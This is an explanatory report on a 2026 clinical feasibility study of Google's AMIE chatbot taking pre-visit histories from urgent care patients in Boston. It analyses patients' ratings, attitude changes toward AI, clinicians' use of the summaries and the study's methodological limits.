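# How patients and clinicians reacted to AMIE's pre-visit interviews in the 2026 study

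## What did the study do, and whom did it ask?

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research chatbot that Google built on its Gemini language models for medical conversations. It interviews a patient by text about a complaint, then offers possible diagnoses. From April to November 2025, a primary care clinic in Boston tried it with real patients, who chatted with it shortly before an urgent care visit (here, a prompt appointment for one new, non-emergency complaint). The treating clinician, a physician or nurse practitioner, received the chat transcript and a summary written by AMIE. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

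The primary outcomes, which the team registered in advance, were the safety of the chats, the quality of the conversation, and the experience of the patients and clinicians. The accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses was a secondary question. This was a single-arm study, meaning every patient used the chatbot, so it has no baseline from ordinary visits to compare the reactions with.

### The chatbot

Until then, Google had tested AMIE on actors, in the format of exams where medical students examine people trained to play patients. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE did about as well as primary care physicians in those tests, and better in some respects. Work on simulated consultations has continued since. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) presents a version that talks to simulated patients over video, whereas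 the Boston patients only typed.

The version used in the clinic ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without additional medical training from the team. The team used prompts and software around the model to shape how it interviewed patients, and adjusted them using feedback from clinicians and trial conversations with AI-simulated patients. Throughout a chat, the system updates a file containing a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint), a note of missing information, and a draft management plan (the tests, treatment and follow-up it would propose).

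A conversation goes through five phases, each with its own prompts:

1. Intake. AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking. It asks about symptoms and medical background. There is no fixed script; the system generates each question from its current list of candidate diagnoses and from the gaps in the file.
3. Diagnostic validation. Further questions try to separate the remaining candidates. AMIE then sums up what it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it.
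4. Assessment. AMIE presents possible diagnoses and options, worded tentatively and with disclaimers, as matters for the patient to raise with the clinician.
5. Wrap-up. The patient can go on asking questions for as long as they like, and AMIE sometimes updates its assessment in reply.

Halfway through the study, after 50 encounters, the team replaced the chatbot's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies had become slow because the research servers lacked computing power. Brodeur and colleagues expected the change to reduce quality very little. The study's ratings combine both halves, although the later patients judged a faster and perhaps slightly weaker system than the earlier ones.

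### One patient's way through the study

Each day a research coordinator went through the clinic's urgent care bookings and picked out adults who met the study's conditions. They had to be established patients of the clinic with a single complaint, have English as the primary language on file, use the clinic's online portal, and own a laptop or desktop computer. Triage staff had already ruled out an emergency. The study excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Patients received an information sheet through the portal, then a phone call, and signed a consent form online. The study offered 25 dollars for the chat and raised this to 50 midway because recruitment was slow.

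Patients took the first survey before the chat. It covered their age, gender, ethnicity, confidence with medical forms and with technology, and how often they used chatbots. It also included the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), a questionnaire on how useful and how dangerous people think AI is.

Then the patient joined a video call with a physician acting as the AI supervisor and shared their screen. Seven internists from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital the clinic belongs to, took turns as supervisor. The supervisor turned off their own camera and microphone and read along as the patient typed. Supervisors had been trained to interrupt if the patient or someone else was in immediate danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if there was a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop any of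 the 100 completed chats.

When the chat ended, the supervisor returned to the same call to answer questions and correct any mistakes AMIE had made. The patient then filled in the second survey, which repeated the GAAIS and added questions on how well AMIE had communicated, most of them from forms for rating doctors. Because patients rated the chatbot just after a physician had gone over its output with them, their ratings may partly reflect the physician's work.

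The urgent care visit took place up to five days after the chat, in person or by video. The patient saw a clinician who was not always their regular doctor and was never the physician who had supervised the chat. Patients then completed the third survey, which included the GAAIS again and questions about the visit, such as whether the clinician had seemed well informed and whether the visit felt more efficient than it would have without AI.

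### What the clinician received

Before the visit, the treating clinician was supposed to read a document containing the full transcript, AMIE's pre-visit summary, and the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE ran as a web application separate from the clinic's electronic records, so research staff had to email the document, and clinicians did not always read it in time.

The team withheld AMIE's management plan from clinicians and patients, and stored it to compare later with the clinicians' own plans. They also withheld the model's reasoning traces, the long working notes it generates before each reply, because nobody would have had time to read them before a visit. The clinicians were therefore reacting to a medical history and a list of diagnoses, with little advice about what to do next. They may have seen some advice in the chat transcript, because AMIE made suggestions when patients asked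 about next steps.

Residents at this clinic, who are doctors still in specialist training, settle the final plan with an attending physician, a fully trained doctor who oversees the case. It is hard to predict which attending that will be. For visits with residents, the study sent the document only to the resident, so the attending who approved the plan may never have seen it.

After the visit, the clinician filled in a survey, giving their differential diagnosis and saying whether they had reviewed the material. If they had, they also reported whether it was helpful or harmful, whether they trusted it, and whether it had changed what they did.

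### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. The team obtained spoken consent by phone from 140 of these patients. Twenty of them never completed the online form and six completed it but missed the chat, so 114 began one.

Fourteen of the 114 patients who began a chat did not complete it. Seven had technical trouble on their side or departed from the protocol, and five ran into system failures. The other two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on file, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, both of which the study excluded. The team stopped recruiting, as planned, after 100 completed chats, or 88% of those begun. The first ten formed a pilot with five attending physicians, after which the team paused to check the data and then continued without changing the protocol.

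Two patients completed the chat but missed their visit. One had a video appointment but was outside Massachusetts that day, so state law did not allow it to go ahead. The other had recovered. The analysis covers the remaining 98 patients.

Brodeur and colleagues report that they enrolled roughly a tenth of all urgent care visits. That matches the 140 phone consents (9.6% of visits), while the 100 completed chats were 7% of visits.

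The 98 patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. About half (51%) were under 50, whereas people over 60 account for more than half of all urgent care visits there. Their sex and race were closer to the clinic's usual mix: about two thirds (68%) were women, 49% were White and 26% were Black or African American. Chatbot use varied, with 38% using one less than once a month or never and 37% several times a week. About a quarter had already asked a chatbot about their own health.

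Eleven of the clinic's 56 attending physicians, 61 of its 110 residents and 5 of its 15 nurse practitioners agreed to take part. Although most of these clinicians were residents, the attendings had 62 of the 100 scheduled visits, the residents 26 and the nurse practitioners 12. The attendings averaged between five and six study patients each, while at least 35 of the 61 residents must have had none.

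### Who answered

Patients answered nearly everything the study sent them. Their clinicians were much less reliable.

| Survey | When | Completed, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, first | Before the chat | 90 (92%) |
| Patient, second | After the chat and the talk with the supervisor | 89 (91%) |
| Patient, third | After the urgent care visit | 88 (90%) |
| Treating clinician | After the urgent care visit | 60 (61%) |

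Brodeur and colleagues compared attitudes over time only among patients who had completed all three surveys, so the comparison includes at most 88 people.

The last row of the table counts visits. Each clinician survey covers one visit with one patient, so a physician who saw six study patients could fill in six surveys. A percentage of clinician surveys is therefore a percentage of visits, and a few busy attendings may account for much of a favourable result. The preprint does not report how many different clinicians completed the 60 surveys. In 16 of them, the clinician had not had a chance to review the material. That leaves 44 surveys with an opinion from someone who had, covering fewer than half of the 98 visits.

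The team also interviewed 20 patients, 16 of them women. The researchers planned to interview patients after their urgent care visit, but too many dropped out before then, so the team began scheduling interviews right after the chat. As a result, some patients had not yet had their visit when they were interviewed. The team also interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients and so had more practice using the summaries than their colleagues. Five of the seven AI supervisors agreed to an interview as well.

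The last group was eight internists, called clinical evaluators, who graded transcripts of the conversations. Three evaluators graded each case, and the study used the median grade. Some had also worked as AI supervisors, but none graded a chat they had watched live.

### The preprint and the Lancet paper

The results appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and, after peer review, in The Lancet in October. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) presented the preprint on Google's research blog on 11 March, in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Both are Google researchers who co-authored the study. Most of the other authors also work at Google, and about a dozen belong to the Boston hospital. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. Schaekermann (2026) announced the Lancet version on 8 October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests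 AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That title goes further than the March post, in which Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam said the study could not quantify any benefit over the usual workflow because it had no controlled comparison.

The Lancet figures reported in the press on patients' and clinicians' reactions match those in the preprint. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the paper has 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript, and in 75% of them clinicians said AMIE had helped them prepare. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives this result as 33 of 44 visits, the same count as in the preprint. Both the preprint and the Lancet paper report that patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat. A clinician called the preparation "somewhat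 harmful" for a single visit. According to Hits Radio, the Lancet paper adds that AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

One count differs between the preprint and news reports of the Lancet version, the number of chats in which the physician supervising AMIE had something to tell the patient. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues described three. In one, the physician asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. That error would fit a model whose knowledge ended in January 2025, though the preprint doesn't explain it. For the Lancet version, Hits Radio reports one hallucination and five chats with added clinical information, while Live Well News reports corrections or additions in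 up to six. The hallucination is presumably the misdated operation. If so, the additions rose from two to five, and a few more patients than the preprint suggested rated AMIE after a physician had filled a gap in what it told them.

The researchers' claims have also become more careful. In the preprint's abstract, they said the study demonstrated "initial feasibility, safety, and user acceptance". In the Lancet wording quoted by Hits Radio, they say it shows initial feasibility, which they assessed partly by the safety of the conversations. They add that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

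## How did patients rate their conversations with AMIE?

Most patients gave the chat good ratings, especially for politeness and listening. They rated it lower than the physicians who later read the same conversations did, and on some questions lower than the actors in Google's earlier tests did.

### The questions

The survey patients took after the chat drew on three forms for grading how doctors communicate. 89 of the 98 patients filled it in.

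The longest of the three is the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ), which takes its name from the regulator of doctors in the United Kingdom. The Boston survey included all eleven of its questions, with "chatbot" in place of "doctor". Seven ask for a mark from "poor" to "very good" on these points:

- being polite
- making the patient feel at ease
- listening
- assessing the medical condition
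- explaining the condition and treatment
- involving the patient in decisions about treatment
- providing or arranging treatment

Two more items are statements about confidentiality and honesty to agree or disagree with. Patients answer the last two with "yes", "no" or "not sure". One is about confidence in the chatbot's ability to provide care, and the other is "I would be completely happy to interact with this chatbot again."

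Patients used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer four questions from the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), a form for examining doctors in training. They rated how far the chatbot had noticed and addressed their concerns, whether it had checked their understanding, and how well it had looked after their welfare. The fourth question was "How empathetic was the chatbot?"

Patients answered one question from the third form, the Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices (PCCBP). They rated how well the chatbot had fostered a relationship with them. Physicians who graded the chats answered the same question, but their version listed what to look for, such as building rapport, respecting the patient's privacy, and expressing care and commitment. The patients' version had no such list, so each patient had to decide what a relationship with a chatbot would consist of.

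Patients gave their answers in several formats. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), Google's main earlier test of AMIE on actors, put such answers on one scale. It labelled every five-point scale from "very favourable" to "very unfavourable". For yes-or-no questions, it counted a positive "yes" as favourable and a negative "no" as unfavourable. Brodeur and colleagues report the Boston ratings in the same terms.

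The survey also asked whether AMIE had written in an understandable way, and whether it had addressed the patient in ways relevant to their identity, such as their race, language or religion. After the urgent care visit, patients were asked whether they agreed with four more statements about the chat, including that it had been helpful and that AMIE had asked appropriate questions. Brodeur and colleagues do not discuss the answers to any of these. This is unfortunate because the statement about helpfulness is the surveys' most direct measure of whether the chat was worth a patient's time.

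### The patients' answers

Patients rated AMIE highest on the GMCPQ for being polite, putting them at ease, listening, and explaining their condition and treatment. On each of the eleven questions, less than 10% of answers were unfavourable, which is at most eight people if all 89 answered. On nine questions, most patients who gave a rating chose a favourable or very favourable answer. The exceptions were confidentiality and honesty, where many patients chose the middle of the scale. Most patients also answered the PACES and PCCBP questions favourably.

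Patients rated AMIE highly on a question about how well it explained their condition and treatment. AMIE had little to explain about treatment, so patients who praised its explanations were probably thinking of the possible diagnoses.

On four GMCPQ questions, more than 20% of patients chose "cannot rate" or "does not apply". These covered involving patients in treatment decisions, providing treatment, confidence in the chatbot's care, and willingness to use it again. The first two concern work that AMIE had explicit instructions to leave to the treating clinician. Patients who did rate AMIE on those two gave it lower marks than on the other questions. Those low marks are weak evidence of the conversation's quality, because AMIE would have had to ignore its instructions to earn high ones.

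Brodeur and colleagues say that the other two questions also suited the study poorly. AMIE provided no care in the usual sense, only an interview and a list of possibilities. The question about using AMIE again fit poorly because patients had used it through a research project and could not book another chat as they would another doctor's appointment.

The finding that a majority of patients would be happy to use AMIE again excludes those who chose "cannot rate". If 18 of the 89 patients did so (just over 20%), 36 happy patients would be a majority of the other 71 but only 40% of everyone who took the survey. The actual number of happy patients may well be higher. Very few said they would not be happy to use AMIE again, so the main uncertainty is how many were happy to and how many had no view.

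Patients did not fill in the GMCPQ about the clinician they saw afterwards, so there is no human score to set beside these.

### Why did physicians give higher marks?

The eight clinical evaluators, the internists who graded the transcripts, used longer versions of PACES and PCCBP with 17 questions about the conversation. Five of these matched questions the patients answered, and the evaluators' grades on those five were close to perfect.

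| Quality | Very favourable | Favourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| Empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 |
| Looking after the patient's welfare | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Fostering a relationship | 85 | 12 | 1 |

Each number is a count of conversations, out of 98. Patients gave lower ratings on each of the four PACES qualities and on the relationship question.

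The evaluators also graded things that patients were not asked about. They gave AMIE the top grade for drawing out the main complaint in 97 conversations and for explaining things clearly in 95. They gave poor grades only for family history (four conversations), past illnesses (two) and medication (one). In 43 conversations, AMIE left out family history, but the evaluators thought this was acceptable.

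Part of the gap between patients' and physicians' ratings may come from the forms. To give top marks for checking understanding, a patient had to choose "does this perfectly", while an evaluator had to choose "confirms patient's knowledge and understanding", which a chat can do without being perfect. The team also kept only the middle of three evaluators' grades, which probably helped AMIE because a single harsh grade was dropped. If each evaluator independently gave the top grade in 80% of conversations, the middle grade would be the top grade in about 90% of them. Patients' marks weren't smoothed this way, because each conversation had only one patient.

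Brodeur and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing earlier research in which patients' and physicians' ratings of a consultation had little correlation. That makes disagreement unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why the physicians gave higher ratings every time, because two groups can disagree about which conversations went well and still give the same ratings on average.

They also suggest that the evaluators graded AMIE with their own profession's habits in mind. Studies of ordinary consultations have found that physicians often miss important parts of a patient's history and interrupt within seconds. A chatbot that works through the whole history and lets people finish would look good by comparison. This seems a reasonable explanation for the history-taking grades, but it is less convincing for empathy, which patients are best placed to judge.

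The initials of all eight evaluators match names on the paper's author list, and one evaluator appears to be among the five people who co-led the study. Most are physicians at the Boston hospital, not Google employees, but they were grading a project they had helped carry out. They also knew they were grading a machine, since the questions refer to "the AI", and they had no conversations between patients and human doctors to grade for comparison. The paper's discussion calls these physicians "blinded", but the blinding described in its methods section applied to the diagnoses and management plans, where the team disguised which came from AMIE and which from the treating clinician.

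In that blinded part, the same eight physicians gave AMIE fewer top grades. They gave its differential diagnosis a top grade in 59 of the 98 cases, and its management plan a top grade for appropriateness in 64. These grades show that the panel was willing to mark AMIE down when it did not know whose work it was grading. They don't prove that the physicians were lenient about the conversations, because diagnosis is harder than being courteous and AMIE may have been worse at it.

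Physicians also approved of Mo, a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan uses in its medical chat service. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) report that physicians rated 95% of Mo's conversations good or excellent and considered none potentially dangerous overall. Brodeur and colleagues regard this as support for their own result, but the physicians were judging safety and medical accuracy, so their ratings are weak evidence on whether physicians overrate a chatbot's manner with patients.

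The authors' involvement and the wording of the forms weaken the evaluators' grades as evidence of how the chats felt to patients. Grades from a panel outside the study that scored human and AI conversations mixed together would be more persuasive. The patients' lower marks are better evidence, although the patients knew that a physician was watching.

### How do the ratings compare with those of actors?

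Most of the earlier evidence on AMIE's manner came from actors. Tu and colleagues had them play patients in 159 medical cases and consult both AMIE and primary care physicians by text, without knowing which was which. The actors rated AMIE significantly better on 25 of 26 measures. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied only when a mistake had occurred and someone had pointed it out. The physicians were at a disadvantage because doctors rarely conduct a whole consultation by typing.

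According to Brodeur and colleagues, real patients rated AMIE lower than actors had on the PACES questions about concerns, understanding, empathy and welfare. On the GMCPQ, their ratings were broadly similar to the actors', except on the questions about trust, where they were consistently lower.

The physicians' grades, by contrast, were higher in Boston than in the simulated consultations. Brodeur and colleagues conclude from this that results with actors carry over to real clinics, though they note that the earlier AMIE ran on an older model. The patients' lower marks make that conclusion harder to accept. If the newer model was better, real patients should have liked it more than the actors liked its predecessor, but on these questions they liked it less. Brodeur and colleagues also say that the lower marks may reflect basic limits of testing a patient-facing system on actors.

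Actors might give kinder ratings than real patients because they have no symptoms to worry about, know the case in advance, and are not handing over a real medical history. They also tend to be good at describing things. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) complain that developers often test health chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate. In 2,053 real conversations, they found that people varied in how they communicated and expressed emotion.

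We can't tell from this whether AMIE would lose its lead over doctors among real patients. Actors may be generous to everyone, in which case real patients would rate human doctors lower too, and AMIE could stay ahead. Tests with actors can still be useful for comparing two systems, or a system with a doctor, but they are a poor way to predict how satisfied real patients will be. The Boston ratings suggest that actors' scores will be too high for empathy and trust in particular.

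### What patients said in interviews

Interviews with 20 patients help explain what people liked. During recruitment, the team offered patients a second payment, equal to the one for the chat, to talk to a researcher about the chatbot. In these remote interviews, researchers asked what patients thought of the chat and how it had affected their preparation for the visit, their understanding and their trust.

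The 20 patients interviewed had volunteered twice, first for the chat and then for the interview. The group had a larger share of women and a smaller share of Black or African American patients than the study as a whole. Eleven were White, three were Black or African American, and two were Asian.

The team analyzed notes of the sessions using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read the material, label what seems important and group the labels into themes. This method is good for finding out what kinds of things people say, but it doesn't measure how many people say them. Brodeur and colleagues use words like "many" and "frequently" without giving counts. They also print no quotations from patients, so readers have only the researchers' wording.

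Interviewees had two main reasons for trying AMIE. Some were curious about the technology, while others expected a short appointment and wanted to organize their thoughts beforehand. They saw the chat as a chance to give their clinician a fuller account of the problem and preferred it to the checklists and questionnaires that clinics usually send through an online portal or hand out before a visit.

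Participants were sceptical at first about what the chatbot could do, but many came to praise it as the conversation went on. The AI supervisors, who were on a video call with the patients, noticed that some had trouble logging in and sharing a screen, but that people took to the chat quickly once it began and needed little help. Older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

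Interviewees frequently called AMIE empathetic and human-like. They said its detailed questions and plain language made them feel understood. They also valued getting health information without a doctor present, because they didn't feel the intimidation or pressure they often felt in a clinic. This may also be why politeness and feeling at ease did so well in the survey, since a chatbot doesn't have to hurry to its next patient.

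Patients also said that the chats made them feel validated. The supervisors warned that a system like AMIE could validate health anxiety too much, though they raised this as a hypothetical problem. The risk is a reason to be careful with ratings of empathy, because a patient may appreciate a reply that feeds a needless worry.

Apart from privacy, the interviewees' main concern was whether AMIE could handle complex or high-risk problems. They wanted clear limits on its use, and thought it suitable for primary care questions but not for emergencies. They also asked for stronger safety guardrails in future versions. Their praise came from using AMIE for the kind of problem they thought suited a chatbot.

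## Did patients come to trust AI more?

Patients thought better of AI in general after chatting with AMIE, and they still did after their urgent care visit. But fewer than half felt that AMIE itself would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

### The attitude scale

Two psychologists at the University of Chester, Schepman and Rodway, developed the GAAIS, the attitude questionnaire used in all three patient surveys. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), they tested 32 statements on 100 UK adults, almost all of them in work. Half the statements were favourable to AI, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and half unfavourable, such as "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". The answers fell into two groups, one about AI's usefulness to society and oneself, the other about concerns.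 They later confirmed this division in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*.

The published scale has 20 statements, 12 about usefulness and 8 about concerns. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores for the concerns, so a higher number always means a more favourable view, and average the two parts separately, as in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, an experiment in which people judged whether faces were real.

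The Boston patients got a shorter version, with nine statements before the chat. The six favourable ones covered being impressed by AI, finding it pleasant, wanting to use it regularly, expecting it to improve people's wellbeing, seeing new opportunities for patients, and being willing to interact with it as a patient. The three unfavourable ones were that AI makes many errors, that it is dangerous, and that hospitals use it unethically. Three of the nine concern healthcare, whereas Schepman and Rodway deliberately kept particular settings out of their statements. The Boston version therefore measures something between attitudes to AI in general and attitudes to medical AI.

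Other researchers have shortened the scale too. A team in China used 15 statements in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*. Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut it to ten after testing it on 1,406 people in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. Brodeur and colleagues don't describe any test of the statements they selected.

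None of the nine statements mentions trust. Schepman and Rodway tried to measure trust with the statement about spying and another about letting an AI system invest one's life savings, but the Boston version includes neither. When Brodeur and colleagues write that "trust increased" on this scale, they are describing a more favourable attitude, which is related to trust but broader.

### What the three surveys found

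The team averaged each patient's answers for each survey, then compared the averages. They did this for all the statements together and for usefulness and concerns separately.

| Score | Before the chat and after it | After the chat and after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | p < 0.001 | p = 0.86 |
| Usefulness | p < 0.001 | p = 0.90 |
| Concerns | p < 0.001 | p = 0.93 |

A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. In the left-hand column, the p values make chance a very unlikely explanation for the improvement after the chat. The right-hand column shows no sign of a further change after the visit, though it doesn't prove that attitudes stayed exactly the same.

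The team used two tests, which are easiest to follow with a small example. The scores below are invented.

| Patient | Before the chat | After the chat | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| E | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The Friedman test compares all three surveys at once. It ranks each patient's own scores from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), then adds up the ranks for each survey. Every patient's lowest score here came before the chat, so that survey's ranks total 6, while the other two surveys' ranks total 15 each. If the surveys didn't differ, each total would be around 12. The p value is about 0.01, which suggests that at least one survey differs from the others.

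The Wilcoxon test then compares two surveys at a time. It ranks the changes in score by size, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. All six invented patients' scores rose after the chat, so the ranks total 21 for rises and 0 for falls, giving a p value of 0.03. Between the chat and the visit, three scores rose and three fell, so the totals are 12 and 9 and the p value is 0.84.

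These p values don't measure how much anyone's attitude changed. If each rise after the chat had been a tenth as large, the ranks and the p value of 0.03 would be the same. With more than 80 patients, even a small shift can produce a p value below 0.001 if most people move in the same direction. Brodeur and colleagues plot the scores but give no averages in the text, and they don't discuss whether the improvement was large enough to matter.

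### Did the extra statements inflate the result?

The surveys after the chat and after the visit each contained 14 attitude statements, five more than the survey before the chat. The five added statements were all favourable to AI: that using it before a visit could help the doctor, that it is qualified to have a clinical conversation, that it looks out for the patient, that the patient would use it before a visit, and that the patient planned to keep asking it about their health.

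Brodeur and colleagues say that they averaged "all individual scale items" for each survey, but not whether this included the five added statements. If it did, the average could rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, a patient who gives every favourable statement a 4 and has a reversed score of 3 on every concern would average 3.67 across the original nine statements. Adding five favourable statements, also scored 4, would raise that average to 3.79.

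The added statements can't explain the whole result, however. They are all favourable, so they would affect only the usefulness score. The concerns score also improved, and it is based on the same three statements in every survey. The second and third surveys had the same 14 statements, so the additions don't affect the comparison between them.

It is harder to rule out that the survey instructions influenced patients' answers. After the chat, the instructions reminded patients that they had answered the same statements before and asked for their views following the experience, which may have hinted that the researchers hoped for a change. The third survey's instructions mentioned attitudes towards AMIE, although the statements were still about artificial intelligence, so some patients may have answered about the chatbot they had just used. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients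 may have given higher ratings because they knew they were being observed.

The result on concerns makes it likely that patients' attitudes improved, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to AMIE. Patients who answered the survey twice, with only a friendly call from a physician in between, might also have shown some improvement.

### Why did so few patients trust the chatbot itself?

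The survey after the chat asked patients whether they agreed that "This chatbot will keep information about me confidential" and "This chatbot is honest and trustworthy." These were AMIE's weakest ratings among the questions that applied to the study. Fewer than half of patients answered favourably and fewer than 10% answered unfavourably, so more than 40% did neither.

Brodeur and colleagues describe this as "persistent concerns about trust", and Fraga (2026) told Brazilian readers in a headline in *Google testa chatbot médico em pacientes reais* that trust is still a problem. That seems too strong, since most of the patients who didn't agree were undecided, and the team asked these two questions only once. So we can't tell whether patients trusted AMIE more or less before they used it, or after they had seen their clinician.

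Patients had reason to be undecided about confidentiality. The supervisor and the treating clinician could read the chat. The hospital also stored the transcripts in the cloud, and its staff removed identifying details before sending the transcripts to Google for analysis. Patients had signed a form authorizing the use of their health information, but they could not tell from the conversation how well the hospital and Google would protect it.

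The other statement combines reliability and honesty, so patients could not rate them separately. A patient who found AMIE's information reliable might still hesitate to call software honest.

Attitudes to AI can improve while trust in a particular chatbot stays modest. A patient whose attitude score rises from 3.0 to 3.4 thinks better of AI than before but is still close to neutral. The questions about attitudes and trust also call for different evidence. A patient who has a good chat learns firsthand that AI can be pleasant and useful, and may come to see it as less dangerous, but learns almost nothing about who will later read the transcript.

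Schepman and Rodway found a similar split when they developed the scale. They took 42 uses of AI from newspaper stories and asked people how capable they thought AI was at each and how comfortable they felt with it. When a use raised strong ethical questions, people were less comfortable with it than their view of AI's abilities would predict. People who were comfortable with particular uses tended to have better attitudes to AI in general, and comfort predicted those attitudes more strongly than perceived ability did. This fits the idea that a comfortable chat can improve someone's view of AI, but the study compared different people at one time and didn't track changes in anyone's attitude.

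### What interviewees wanted to know

The 20 patients who gave interviews raised concerns about data privacy and asked for clearer information about what happens to their data. According to Brodeur and colleagues, they were thinking partly of future use in clinics, when patients might chat with a system like AMIE without the study's explicit consent process, and they wanted to know how their information would reach their clinician.

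This kind of distrust is probably easier to reduce than doubts about AI's abilities. A clinic can tell patients who receives the transcript, how long it will be kept and whether a company may use it. Improving the AI's conversation alone would do little to answer those questions.

The study could not test the interviewees' doubts about using AMIE in emergencies, because no patient had to go from the chat to emergency care. A patient could reasonably trust AMIE with a sore knee but not with chest pain, yet in the surveys patients gave a single answer about the chatbot as a whole.

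### Do other patients trust medical AI?

Other research also finds that patients' views depend on who they are and what the AI is doing. Refractor's *AI in Health* reports on an international survey, led by the physician Felix Busch, of hospital patients. Among self-described AI experts, 83.3% had a positive view of its use in healthcare, compared with 38.0% of those who said they knew little about it. The Boston improvement fits that pattern, since using a chatbot is one way to become familiar with AI. But people who already like AI are more likely to learn about it, so the survey can't show that familiarity causes approval.

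Busch's survey also found that about 56% of patients in very poor health had a negative view of medical AI, compared with about 7% of those in very good health, according to Refractor. The survey didn't establish why. The Boston study left out emergencies, so its results may not apply to seriously ill people, who have more at stake if an AI system makes a mistake.

Brodeur and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence from Moore, Ellis and colleagues (2025), who interviewed patients who had used a chatbot built into a health system's electronic records. Some patients, particularly those from groups that have historically distrusted healthcare, said they trusted it more because it was convenient and didn't judge them. In focus groups by Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), patients were more comfortable with AI that takes notes than with a virtual figure that talks to them. AMIE is closer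 to the virtual figure, which makes its favourable reception more notable.

### Is the improvement likely to last?

The urgent care visit came at most five days after the chat, so the study can show only that attitudes held up for a short time. The novelty may not have worn off by then. The team checked patients' medical records eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis, but did not survey the patients again. A fourth survey at that point would have been valuable because many patients would have known whether AMIE's suggestions had been right.

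Brodeur and colleagues cite experience with remote medical appointments, where trust grew with repeated use and early encounters influenced later ones. If the same holds for chatbots, one good chat is a useful start, but a later mistake or data leak could undo the trust it built. They also cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human clinicians. The Boston patients used AMIE through their own clinic, with a physician on the call, and may have extended some of their trust in the clinic to the chatbot.

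Patients can trust AI too much. The AI supervisors warned that patients might rely too heavily on a system like AMIE, and Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could not always tell good medical advice from bad. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases. Its first suggestion was right in only 55, so a patient who trusted AMIE enough to accept that suggestion as the answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

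## How useful did clinicians find the summaries?

Clinicians who could look at AMIE's material before a visit found it helpful about three-quarters of the time. But for more than half of the visits, either the clinician couldn't look at it beforehand or nobody returned a survey.

### Why did some clinicians not read them?

Treating clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%) that they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the visit.

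Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to delivery by email, which was necessary because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. Research staff first had to store each transcript securely on the clinic's systems, which took time. Some patients may have chatted with AMIE on the day of their visit, leaving staff little time to do this.

The team expects fewer delays if software delivers the documents automatically. That should help with late emails, but it wouldn't give a busy clinician more time to read. The survey asked whether clinicians had "an opportunity to review" the information, and someone who received it just before a full morning of appointments could reasonably answer no. Clinicians who answered no could write down their reasons, but the preprint doesn't report them.

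It is also unclear how much the other clinicians read, because those who skimmed the summary are counted the same as those who read the full transcript.

### The ratings

The other 44 surveys came from clinicians who had been able to review the material. They rated it on three five-point scales.

| Question | Most favourable | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable | Most unfavourable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
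| Was preparing with AMIE helpful? | 18 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Was it harmless? | 25 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you trust the information? | 10 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Clinicians called the preparation very helpful in 18 surveys and somewhat helpful in 15. They gave these ratings after seeing the patient, so they knew how well AMIE's account matched the patient, but they had to guess how the visit would have gone without the preparation.

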